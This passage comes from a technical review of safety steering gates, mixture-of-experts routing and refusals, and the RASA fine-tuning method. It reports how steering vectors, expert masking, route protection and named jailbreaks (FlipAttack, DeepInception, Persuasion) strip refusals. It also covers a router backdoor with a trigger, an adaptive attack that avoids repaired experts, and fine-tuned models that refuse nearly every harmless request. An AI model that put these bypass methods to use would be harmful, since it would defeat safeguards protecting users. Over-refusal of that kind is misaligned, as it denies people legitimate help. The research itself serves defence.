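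After its gate fires, ALTSTEER first pushes the model towards refusing and then gradually towards explaining why and offering a safe alternative. Increasing the number of refusals was not its main purpose. On Llama-3.1, the share of responses to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61%. But 18% of the responses with an alternative also leaked harmful information, compared with 9% without steering. ALTSTEER therefore looks more suited to improving refusals than to obtaining them from a model that would otherwise comply.

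### Gating token by token

The versions of CAST and ALTSTEER described so far decide whether to steer before the model starts answering, which is too early for failures that develop during the answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied one such failure, in which a model reasons its way to a wrong answer on a medical exam question it usually gets right. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could hardly distinguish these failures from others, with a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. At the end of the answer, balanced accuracy was 62.3%, which is still modest.

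A gate for this kind of failure has to score every token as the model writes it, and the system adds the vector only where the gate fires. A single false alarm matters less than in CAST because it changes one token's activation rather than the whole response, but there are far more chances for one. A gate with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each token would fire at least once in 95% of harmless 300-token answers.

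Liu tried this on 300 questions with Llama-3.1-8B. At each token, a probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the system steered if the estimate was below 0.5. It steered at 93% of tokens, and still at 61% with a stricter cutoff of 0.3. Xun's gate had the opposite problem and never fired on the cases that needed steering.

The likely cause is that the probe was trained only on activations from the last token of finished answers. Activations from the middle of an argument differ from those at the end, whether or not the argument is going well, so the probe was scoring inputs unlike its training data. Testing the probe on finished answers would not reveal this distribution shift within a single response.

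The gate still limited the damage. The model answered 60.0% of the questions correctly without steering, 52.0% with steering at every token, and 57.0% with steering only at flagged tokens. The stricter cutoff gave 61.3%, and steering more strongly as the probe's confidence fell gave 62.7%. None of the gated results differed reliably from no steering. A better gate might not have helped much, because the vector was ineffective. In Liu's main experiments, 29 ways of applying fixed vectors like this one produced no reliable improvement on medical questions.

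### Checking only the token where the model decides

If a failure always happens at a predictable point, the gate can check only that point, and its designers can train the probe on the same kind of token it will read. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) did this in *Human Interventions as Labels*, an October study of AI agents. They chose cases where the agent asks a clarifying question when the request is already clear, which is annoying but not dangerous.

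The agent receives a one-line task, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It must reply with an action or a question. Scenarios come in pairs with the same instruction but different items, so that the request is clear in one and ambiguous in the other. A good gate has to suppress the question when the request is clear and allow it when the request is ambiguous. Five of the 13 model families were suitable because they sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests. Four of them asked needless questions 84% to 90% of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so 36% of the time.

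The gate combines two probes at the last token of the prompt. One predicts whether the model will ask for clarification, and the other detects whether the request is ambiguous. The gate fires only if the model is about to ask and the request appears clear. The system then changes the activation once, along a single direction, and does not intervene in the rest of the reply.

Zavattari and colleagues ran the gated system on Qwen2.5-3B in three runs of 200 new scenarios each. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The model no longer asked two to four of its roughly 93 justified questions per run, and it acted on an ambiguous request slightly more often (11 times instead of 8 in the first run). A simulated overseer, which watched some of the episodes, had to step in more often when the system prompt told the model to avoid unnecessary questions (80, 66 and 82 times, compared with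 67, 65 and 72 without that instruction).

Two controls kept the gate but replaced the direction. One used a random direction. The other used a "style" direction, the difference between the model's activations under a system prompt to always ask and under one to never ask. Neither had any effect on Qwen. On gemma-2-2b, however, the style direction cut the overseer's burden, a weighted count of episodes watched and corrected, by 89%, compared with 63% for the direction learned from the agent's behaviour. This may be because the two directions overlap considerably in gemma (cosine 0.48 to 0.53) but are almost perpendicular in Qwen (cosine 0.05 to 0.12).

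Zavattari and colleagues conclude that "selectivity lives in the gate" and that the best direction depends on the model, so they advise investing in the gate and trying several directions. The claim about directions follows directly from the gemma result. To support the claim about the gate, they would need to show how many justified questions disappear when the same direction is applied without it, and they do not report that comparison. CAST's original test did include an always-on condition. There the gate clearly supplied the selectivity, cutting refusals of harmless prompts on the smallest Qwen from 96.4% to 2.2%. The agent study's gate was not perfectly selective either, as it fired on two of 36 unrelated test questions.

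The study reports the effect of applying the direction to needless questions without a gate for all five models. The strong push moves the activation well past its typical value in episodes where the model acted, and the mild push moves it just to that value.

| Model | Depth of the layer in the network | Questions turned into actions, strong push | Mild push | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
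| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% of 74 | 20% | 0 |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% of 76 | 12% | 0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% of 79 | 20% | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% of 81 | 16% | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% of 24 | 75% | 0 |

The random directions had only the mild push, so the fair comparison is with the mild column, where the effect is much smaller except in Phi-4. The best layer also varied widely between models, so a developer could not copy the settings from one to another.

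Perhaps the most useful result for designers is that the ambiguity probe's direction was good for deciding when to steer but useless for steering. In four of the models, the probe showed that the request was clear even when the model went on to ask a question. Yet pushing the activation along the probe's direction, towards "clear", removed at most one of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. CAST allows for this by using separate condition and behaviour vectors, whereas ALTSTEER uses its refusal vector for both purposes.

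Unlike the other models, Phi-4 had activations much closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous when it asked a needless question than when it acted. A gate that requires a clear reading would probably be less reliable on such a model, but the gated system ran only on Qwen and gemma. The setting is also very small and tidy. Zavattari and colleagues point out that an input designed to fool the ambiguity probe could make the gate force a wrong action.

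### Gates for single dimensions

Steering can do unnecessary damage even when the gate fires at the right moment, because the system adds the full vector to all the numbers, or dimensions, that make up an activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two further gates that operate on each dimension separately.

The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only dimensions that carry information about the unwanted behaviour. For each dimension $d$, the team calculates an AUROC for how well its value alone separates unwanted from acceptable text. A result of 0.5 means that the dimension carries no information. The gate keeps the dimension if

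$$\left|\text{AUROC}_d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| > 7\sigma_0, \qquad \sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_1+N_2+1}{12\,N_1N_2}}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of examples and $\sigma_0$ is the spread that chance alone would produce. With 700 examples of each kind, $\sigma_0$ is about 0.015, and the gate keeps dimensions with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The second gate works at every token. It treats a dimension's values in unwanted and in acceptable text as two bell curves, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more probable under the unwanted curve. Suppose the curves are equally wide, with averages of 2 and 0. A value of 1.4 would then be steered and a value of 0.6 would not, because it already looks acceptable. The full update is

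$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

where $g$ is an ordinary gate such as CAST's, $m^{\text{sep}}$ and $m^{\text{post}}$ are lists of ones and zeros from the two new gates, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. AlphaSteer pursues a similar aim by learning a steering rule that barely affects benign inputs.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to produce toxic continuations. They ran CAST's check at every token, unlike the original CAST, and compared methods at settings that kept the loss of general ability within a fixed limit. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.70% with CAST and 2.14% with CAST plus the new gates. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures were 6.42%, 3.56% and 2.12%. The new gates reduced toxicity more when added to DSAS, a method that scales the steering by a probe's output instead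 of switching it on or off. On Gemma, 3.52% of continuations were toxic with DSAS alone and 0.48% with DSAS plus the new gates.

Gates that only remove steering can make it more effective, probably because each push does less damage, so developers can push harder before general ability suffers. However, these gates cannot correct a missed activation, because the formula adds nothing when $g$ is zero. They reduce the harm from steering more than necessary, including some of the harm from spurious activations.

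Fereidouni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the second gate, but their CAST results are less consistent. For toxicity on Gemma, the first gate alone did better than the second alone (2.78% compared with 3.06%), and using both was best. When the task was to stop the model from mentioning a concept such as "baby" or "football", the first gate alone made CAST worse on Gemma, and the second gate alone did slightly better than both together.

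## Expert routing and refusal in mixture-of-experts models

An MoE model may refuse a harmful request because its routers sent the tokens to experts that specialise in refusing. In that case, a routing error could remove the refusal, much as happens when a steering gate fails to activate. Or the routers may have sent the request to the same experts as a harmless one, and those experts produced a refusal because they received different activations. The model could then make many routing errors and still refuse.

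### How a small change swaps an expert

Suppose a layer has four experts with router scores of 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and −1.00, and $k$ is 2. The first two experts run, with 73% and 27% of the weight after rescaling. If a rounding error raises the third score by 0.02, the third expert replaces the second and takes over its 27%. If the error raises the first score instead, the same two experts run and their weights shift by only 0.4 of a percentage point.

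The swap changes the layer's output by about

$$0.27\,\big(E_3(x) - E_2(x)\big)$$

so its effect depends on how differently the two experts process this particular token. If they do nearly the same thing, the swap hardly matters. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that two different routes can even give identical token probabilities, which means that nobody can reliably infer the route from the answer.

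The effect also depends on $k$, because the lowest-ranked expert that still runs has at most $1/k$ of the rescaled weight. That limit is half in Mixtral, where $k$ is 2, and an eighth in a model where $k$ is 8.

Near ties are common in real models. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the gap between the last expert selected and the first one rejected in Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer. The median gap was between 0.05 and 0.08, and the gap was below 0.1 in 62% to 79% of routing decisions.

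### Route changes without an attacker

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can vary between two programs that run the same model, or within one program as the number of simultaneous requests changes. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the serving program SGLang to answer 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran the same text through the training program Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different route in at least one of the model's 48 MoE layers.

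The route changes affected the model's predictions. Ma and colleagues measured the disagreement between SGLang's and Megatron's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which has no routers. When Megatron reused the routes that SGLang had recorded, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's.

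Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes routes more often. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that with 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 31% of tokens had a different top-ranked expert and 87% had at least one change among their eight experts. The routers kept their original precision, so the changes came from errors in the activations that reached them. Felicio found that the set of experts changed in 40% to 57% of routing decisions at 4 bits. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 0.53 replaced experts out of eight in OLMoE and 0.80 in Qwen3. The studies used different compression methods, which probably explains some of the variation.

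Most of these route changes seem to do little damage on their own. In a forced-route test, Sakthivel and colleagues imposed the quantized OLMoE's routes on the full-precision model. Its average prediction loss rose by 0.0023, compared with 0.0866 for the quantized model, so the changed routes accounted for only 2.7% of the increase. Most swaps were between the experts ranked eighth and ninth, which apparently had nearly the same effect on the token. Leaving the routers unquantized reduced route changes by a fifth but slightly increased the loss.

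Other experiments found a larger effect. Felicio counted how often compression changed the model's most probable next token, then repeated the test with the original router scores restored. Routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changed tokens at 4 bits and 48% to 66% at 8 bits. The share is larger at 8 bits because milder compression causes fewer errors of other kinds, which also makes the total smaller. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that imposing a quantized model's expert-selection scores on the original model significantly worsened its predictions in both Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. The disagreement with Sakthivel and colleagues may arise partly because imposing scores can also change how much weight each expert receives, and partly because swapping a single expert in Mixtral can affect up to half of the experts' combined output.

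An average over all tokens could also hide damage to the few that matter most for a refusal. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the routers' choices with alternative routes on correct solutions to problems. The routers chose well for tokens that the model predicted confidently, but their choices for harder tokens were rarely among the best routes. If the first words of an answer to a borderline request are also hard to predict, a swap there could matter more than the average indicates.

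*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested refusals directly, but on three small dense models. When the software processed the same prompts in batches of different sizes, the automatic safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. A manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. When Kadadekar retested 55 prompts whose labels had changed, 22 changed again with the standard software and none changed with software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size.

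Rounding can therefore reverse a refusal even in a model without routers. In an MoE model, rounding can also do so by changing the route, but none of these experiments measured how often a natural route change turns a refusal into an answer.

### Do harmful prompts use different experts?

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, ran ten harmless and ten harmful prompts through Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. Siddiky counted how often each expert ran and classed 216 as shared by both groups of prompts. Another 22 ran noticeably more often on harmless prompts, and 18 on harmful ones. A second measure used gradients to estimate how strongly each expert's router weights influenced the model's loss. By that measure, 245 experts were shared, six were more important for harmless prompts, and five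 were more important for harmful ones.

Siddiky set the cutoffs for these classes after looking at the data and used only ten prompts per group. Some of the differences could come from the prompts' subjects rather than their harmfulness.

Siddiky then used 100 harmful prompts to test whether the less evenly shared experts affect refusals. Each test suppressed the five experts most strongly associated with harmless prompts, according to one of the two measures. A response counted as restricted if the model refused or otherwise gave no meaningful help.

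| Responses out of 100 | Experts chosen by frequency | Experts chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted before suppression | 24 | 34 |
| Restricted after suppression | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from restricted to unrestricted | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from unrestricted to restricted | 8 | 3 |

Mixtral helped with most of the harmful prompts even before suppression, so there were few refusals to lose. The two unmodified runs also differed by ten refusals, about as many as suppression removed. If suppression had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would then occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1%, so the gradient result is more convincing. But Siddiky did not suppress random experts for comparison, so general damage to the model could explain part of the drop. The two tests suggest that these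 experts contribute to refusals but that no group of five controls them.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared Mixtral, OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found less uniform results. They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through each model and recorded which expert ranked first in every layer for the last five tokens. For each expert, they calculated the difference between the two groups in how often it ranked first. They summarised these differences with entropy, which is low if a few experts account for most of the difference and high if many do. The table gives their results without a system prompt (instructions that an operator places before the user's prompt), together with the number of expert sets that each router can choose.

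| | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| Experts used per token ($k$) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Possible sets of experts in a layer | 35,960 | 4.4 billion | 28 |
| Entropy, top-ranked expert only | 1.42 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| Entropy, all selected experts | 2.20 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

When Marbut and colleagues counted only the top-ranked expert, routing differences were much more concentrated in gpt-oss and OLMoE than in Mixtral. Much of that concentration disappeared when they counted every expert that ran. In gpt-oss, the top expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting only the top expert leaves out most of what the layer computes.

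An expert that runs more often on harmful prompts does not necessarily produce refusals. To test this, Marbut and colleagues derived a steering direction from each expert's outputs and measured how often steering with it led the model to give a substantive answer to a harmful prompt, as judged by GPT-4o. In gpt-oss without a system prompt, directions from experts with large routing differences succeeded 32% of the time on average, compared with 12% for randomly chosen experts. The figures were 25% and 23% in Mixtral, and 27% and 28% in OLMoE. Routing differences therefore helped to locate experts useful for steering in gpt-oss, but not in the other two models. Marbut and colleagues suggest that some experts may detect harmful content while others produce the refusal, and that the experts identified by routing statistics are mainly the detectors.

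Part of the refusal signal reaches a layer's output without passing through its experts. A direction taken from the full activations suppressed refusals better than one taken from the experts' outputs. At the same layer and token position, a single expert's direction had on average 54% of the effect of the full-activation direction, and a combination of all the selected experts' directions had 61%. Averaged over both methods, the figure was 76% without a system prompt but less than 50% with one that asked for safe behaviour. Marbut and colleagues suspect that attention carries the system prompt's instructions, in which case part of the refusal would not depend on which experts run.

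### Separating topic from refusal

Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in topic as well as intent, so a router could separate a request for malware from a request for a recipe by topic alone. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) made three comparisons in *RARE* to distinguish the effects of topic, response and intent.

In the first comparison, Zhang and colleagues supplied two responses to the same harmful request, one that refused and one that complied. For each response, they found the eight experts used most in each layer over the whole response. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests. The table gives the average number of experts, out of eight, that the two responses shared.

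| Model | Refusal and compliance, same request | Two refusals, different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Refusing and complying used nearly the same experts, whereas changing the request made a larger difference, although only a modest one in Qwen3.

The second comparison used coding and translation requests, with and without an added opening that makes the model refuse. Zhang and colleagues measured routing differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the routers distribute their weights identically. Adding the opening produced a divergence of only 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation. The divergence between coding and translation requests was 0.41 without the opening and 0.34 with it.

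For the third comparison, Zhang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on a similar topic. For example, they paired a request for a plan to hack into a government database with one for a plan to protect it. The divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.23 for random pairs of harmless ones. Intent may have some effect on routing, though less than topic. It may account for only part of the 0.10, because some rewrites changed more than the intent. One replaced a question about interfering in a marriage with one about courtship.

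These results suggest that some of the differences found by Siddiky and by Marbut and colleagues reflect topic. But averaging over many tokens could hide different routing at the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues also do not rule out experts associated with particular behaviours. Topic may also influence some models' routers less strongly. According to Siddiky, Mixtral's developers found that its routing often followed syntax more than subject.

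### Steering can change the route

Adding a steering vector $v$ to the activation that enters a router with matrix $R$ changes the router's scores by $Rv$. This may be enough to change which experts are selected in that layer and in later ones. So even if a safeguard's gate fires correctly, the safeguard could still cause the wrong experts to be selected downstream.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem when they applied four existing steering methods to Mixtral. The average success rate was 9.5%, but it rose to 51.8% when they kept the routes the model would have used without steering. Their method, RARE, limits changes to the router scores while changing the activations that the experts process. When they tested whether steering could make six MoE models comply with harmful requests, the average attack success rate (the share of requests for which a classifier judged the response harmful)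 was 14.6% without route protection and 53.3% with it. RARE also raised average accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 41.0% to 58.6%, while an older steering method reached 42.2%.

Marbut and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary steering worked despite routing. Steered models gave substantive answers to 66% to 94% of harmful prompts, depending on the model and system prompt. Their method finds the most effective layer and steers only that one, whereas Zhang and colleagues steered 16 to 30 layers, depending on the model, and so could have disturbed many more routers. The studies also judged success differently. Without steering or a system prompt, Mixtral already had a success rate of 46% in Marbut and colleagues' study, compared with 12% in Zhang and colleagues' study.

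Route protection therefore seems useful for some steering methods and unnecessary for others. Neither study steered an MoE model towards refusing, as a safeguard usually would, so developers still need to check whether their own refusal vector changes the routes.

### Concentrated or distributed safety

In their steering experiments with protected routes, Zhang and colleagues kept the routes nearly constant, changed the activations, and obtained many harmful answers that the models would not otherwise have given. The same experts can therefore take part in both refusal and compliance. Their comparison of refusing and complying responses also supports this conclusion, but the steering experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the models' behaviour.

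Other interventions show that the choice of experts also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested SAFEx, an earlier method that masks experts identified as important for safety. Across the six models, it raised the average rate of harmful responses from 8.9% to 32.0%. It also reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 77.8% to 50.1%, so the masked experts clearly affect much more than refusals. Liang and colleagues found that retraining a small set of experts can repair a model's refusals. A few experts can thus strongly influence refusals, even if the route alone does not determine whether the model refuses.

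Marbut and colleagues suggest the number of experts as a possible explanation for why safety looks more concentrated in OLMoE and gpt-oss than in Mixtral. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, so each one has to handle many kinds of token, while OLMoE and gpt-oss have enough experts for some to specialise narrowly.

The value of $k$ also changes the effect of a swap. Replacing one of Mixtral's two experts can change up to half of their combined output, but the lost expert is less likely to be a safety specialist. Replacing one of gpt-oss's four experts changes only about a quarter of the output, but the lost expert could be a specialist. Whether a swap affects a refusal would then depend on the lost expert's weight and how easily another expert can perform its function.

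OLMoE does not fit this explanation well. It has twice as many experts per layer as gpt-oss, yet its routing differences did not yield useful steering directions. It also gave substantive answers to 64% of harmful prompts without steering or a system prompt, compared with 10% for gpt-oss, so it may have had less refusal behaviour to locate. The three models also differ in size, training data and safety training. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models with different numbers of experts and values of $k$.

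## Safety training that changes routes instead of repairing experts

Developers who want an MoE model to refuse more harmful requests usually fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, including those in the experts and the routers, and its loss depends only on how closely the model's answers match the refusals. If an expert contributes to dangerous answers, training can lower the loss either by changing what that expert does or by teaching the router to send it fewer harmful requests. If only the router changes, the expert remains unsafe, and a differently worded request might still reach it.

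Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. The model sends harmful inputs to experts that already refuse, and the unsafe experts stay as they were. They expect such a model to fail when a new disguise sends a harmful request back to the unsafe experts. They also expect it to refuse too many harmless requests, because the experts that refuse come to dominate.

### Forcing the old routes on a retrained model

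Liang and colleagues tested OLMoE for the shortcut using three published jailbreaks, which are ways of disguising a harmful request so that a model answers it. FlipAttack alters the text at the character level, DeepInception places the request inside nested stories, and Persuasion rewrites it with persuasive arguments. They retrained OLMoE both with full fine-tuning and with their own method, RASA.

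The researchers recorded which experts the original model's routers selected in each layer while it processed the jailbreak prompts. They then made the retrained models use those experts while processing these prompts, but let the models' own routers select experts while generating the responses. The table gives harmlessness, the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless.

| | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
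|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Full fine-tuning, own routes | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning, original routes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| RASA, own routes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RASA, original routes | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With the old routes, harmlessness fell by 0.38 to 0.46 after full fine-tuning, which suggests that the training had not thoroughly repaired the experts. Harmlessness also fell by about 0.4 on Mixtral, so the effect is not limited to OLMoE.

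Even with the old routes, the fully fine-tuned OLMoE was safer than the original. About a quarter of the improvement remained on FlipAttack, two fifths on Persuasion and half on DeepInception. Liang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning repaired the experts to some extent, but not enough. Some of the improvement that remained could have come from changes to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens and which full fine-tuning also modifies. The experiment also did not fix the routes while the model wrote its answer, so new routes could still have helped then.

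The routes had not changed dramatically. Liang and colleagues looked at the experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks than on plainly worded requests. (They call these "safety-critical experts", a name other researchers use for experts that help a model refuse.) After full fine-tuning, these jailbreak-linked experts still ran 82% to 85% as often on jailbreak prompts as before. The shortcut therefore leaves most of the old traffic going to the same experts.

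RASA changed the routes much less than full fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence from the original routing of 0.004 to 0.006, compared with 0.022 to 0.054. Forcing the original routes on the RASA model was therefore a mild intervention. Its high scores show that its safety depends little on new routes, but they don't show how a large disruption would affect it. Some of the drop after full fine-tuning could be general damage from making retrained experts process tokens that the new routing would have sent elsewhere.

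Another reason for caution is that full fine-tuning produced very poor models. In a separate comparison, OLMoE fully fine-tuned against DeepInception refused practically every harmless question in XSTest, a test for over-refusal, and solved about 1% of GSM8K problems, down from 62%. A model that refuses practically everything scores perfectly on harmlessness whether or not it can recognise harm, and the old routes may simply have disrupted these indiscriminate refusals. RASA used no general-purpose training data. If the full fine-tuning used none either, it was cruder than what developers normally do, and the experiment doesn't show how common the shortcut is after more careful training.

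*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides separate evidence that a router can carry a trained change. The experiment froze the experts in OLMoE and trained the routers to produce a target behaviour whenever a trigger appeared in the input. The model then showed the behaviour on about 99.8% of inputs with the trigger. Masking the expert in each layer most associated with the trigger lowered this to about 23%, while masking comparable experts had little effect. The target behaviour was not refusal, so the experiment shows only that the mechanism is possible.

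### How RASA works

RASA (routing-aware safety alignment) alternates between training the experts and training the routers, so that a change in the routes cannot substitute for a change in the experts. Each of its three rounds begins with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful aim. The model refuses one, a plainly worded anchor prompt, and answers the other, a jailbreak version. Liang and colleagues recheck the model's responses in each round and discard a pair if the model answers the anchor or refuses the jailbreak. The method therefore needs a model that already refuses plain requests, and it may not work on one with little safety training.

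The next step is to find the experts to repair. For expert $e$ in layer $l$, the activation discrepancy is

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{active}_{l,e} \mid \mathcal{B}_{adv}) - P(\text{active}_{l,e} \mid \mathcal{B}_{anchor})$$

where $\mathcal{B}_{adv}$ contains the jailbreak prompts and $\mathcal{B}_{anchor}$ the anchors. An expert that runs for 30% of the jailbreak inputs and 12% of the anchors has a discrepancy of 0.18. Because the paired prompts ask for the same thing, the comparison largely avoids the confusion between topic and intent that affects comparisons of harmful and harmless prompts. However, it can pick up experts that merely process odd formatting or fictional dialogue.

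RASA then freezes the routers and trains only the experts with the highest scores. The target for each jailbreak is a refusal $y$, and the loss is the usual one for predicting text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{expert} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the jailbreak prompt and $y_t$ is the refusal's $t$-th token. Another language model writes refusals in varied wording, so that the experts don't just learn one stock phrase. With the routers frozen, the training cannot lower the loss by adjusting their weights.

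In the last step, RASA freezes the experts and trains the routers. For each layer, it averages the routers' softmax weights over the anchors, giving $\bar p^{(l)}_{anchor}$, and over the jailbreaks, giving $\bar p^{(l)}_{adv}$. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{router} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(\bar p^{(l)}_{anchor}\,\|\,\bar p^{(l)}_{adv}\big)$$

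Suppose a layer has two experts, with average weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the anchors and 0.5 each on the jailbreaks. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. Training can change only the jailbreak weights, so it pulls them towards 0.7 and 0.3. Because the loss compares batch averages, an individual jailbreak could still take an unusual route without raising the loss much.

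The method uses a modest amount of compute. For OLMoE, finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one H100 processor, and each training round took about four minutes on four of them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, these steps took 1.5 hours and nine minutes, respectively.

### What happens without one of the phases

Training only the routers fails. On OLMoE, harmlessness was 0.18 on FlipAttack and 0.08 on DeepInception, below the original model's 0.47 and 0.10. Sending jailbreaks along the routes of refused requests helps little if the experts on those routes still produce compliant answers. This result also limits the shortcut hypothesis. Changing routes may work only alongside changes elsewhere in the network, which full fine-tuning can make. Or the routers may need training on the refusals themselves, since the consistency loss only trains them to imitate average routes.

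Training only the experts works much better. When Liang and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack, harmlessness on OLMoE was 1.00, 0.90 and 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the full method. They add the router phase for two reasons. The repaired set never includes every unsafe expert, so an unfamiliar attack might reach one that training missed. Changing the experts also alters the activations that enter later routers, which can send harmless requests to experts that now refuse more readily.

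The evidence for the second reason is mixed. Without the router phase, over-refusal after FlipAttack training on OLMoE doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, but in the other five combinations of model and attack it changed by between −0.02 and +0.10. The evidence for the first reason is weaker. On OLMoE, the expert-only versions did about as well against unfamiliar attacks as the full method. Training the router and experts at the same time usually lowered harmlessness slightly and increased over-refusal, which Liang and colleagues attribute to conflicting updates.

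### Did RASA repair the right experts?

To test whether the selected experts were necessary, Liang and colleagues restored those experts' original weights in the RASA-trained OLMoE. Harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92. But RASA changes only the experts it selects, so restoring them undoes nearly all the expert training, whereas most of the randomly chosen experts had never changed. The test confirms that the safety improvement depends on the repaired experts and not just the new routers. It provides little evidence on whether a different choice of experts would have worked as well.

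To test sufficiency, Liang and colleagues copied the repaired experts into the original model, which raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74. The remaining gap is presumably due to the missing router training.

Training random experts is a better check on the selection. Surprisingly, random experts reached the same harmlessness as the selected ones on the attack used for training, at least where Liang and colleagues give a clear comparison. After training on FlipAttack, they also scored 0.96 on DeepInception, an unfamiliar attack, compared with 0.18 for the selected experts. But over-refusal rose by between 0.22 and 0.72 across the two models and three attacks. Liang and colleagues argue that random experts block attacks by disturbing the routes, which would be another case of the shortcut. The model may simply have learned to refuse almost anything. In either case, careful selection seems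 to matter more for preserving answers to harmless requests than for blocking the attack.

Integrated gradients, an independent method that ranks experts by their estimated contribution to an output, chose a similar set. Of the experts chosen by either method, 58% to 66% were chosen by both, compared with about 7% by chance. Training the experts chosen by integrated gradients gave harmlessness within 0.02 of RASA's, but the ranking took about 40 times as long.

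RASA selects experts mostly from the early layers. Each batch selects 128 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, and a complete run selects 234 to 265 different ones, of which 86% to 96% are in the first four of the 16 layers. Those four layers contain only 256 experts, so RASA must train more than three quarters of them over a run. (Liang and colleagues also describe the selection as 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) Some of RASA's advantage over random selection may therefore come from training early layers, whichever experts it picks there. Training random experts from the same four layers would be a fairer control.

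### Unfamiliar attacks and harmless requests

RASA works best against the kind of attack used in training. Qwen3 trained against Persuasion had a harmlessness of 1.00 on Persuasion, 0.06 on DeepInception and 0.00 on FlipAttack. The three attacks share some jailbreak-linked experts on OLMoE, with overlaps of 0.31 to 0.38, but repairing the shared ones is evidently not enough. Training on all three attacks together gave at least 0.98 on each. OLMoE still scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.87 when the same attacks were applied to harmful requests from a different collection, StrongREJECT.

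They also designed an attack against RASA, their own defence. The attacker has full access to the model and searches for added text that makes it comply while keeping activity in the repaired experts low. This attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. The fully fine-tuned model had refused almost every ordinary jailbreak, so the 60% success rate supports the claim that full fine-tuning leaves usable routes to unsafe behaviour. But this was one attack on one model, and an attacker who ignored the routes or used a different search method might do better against RASA.

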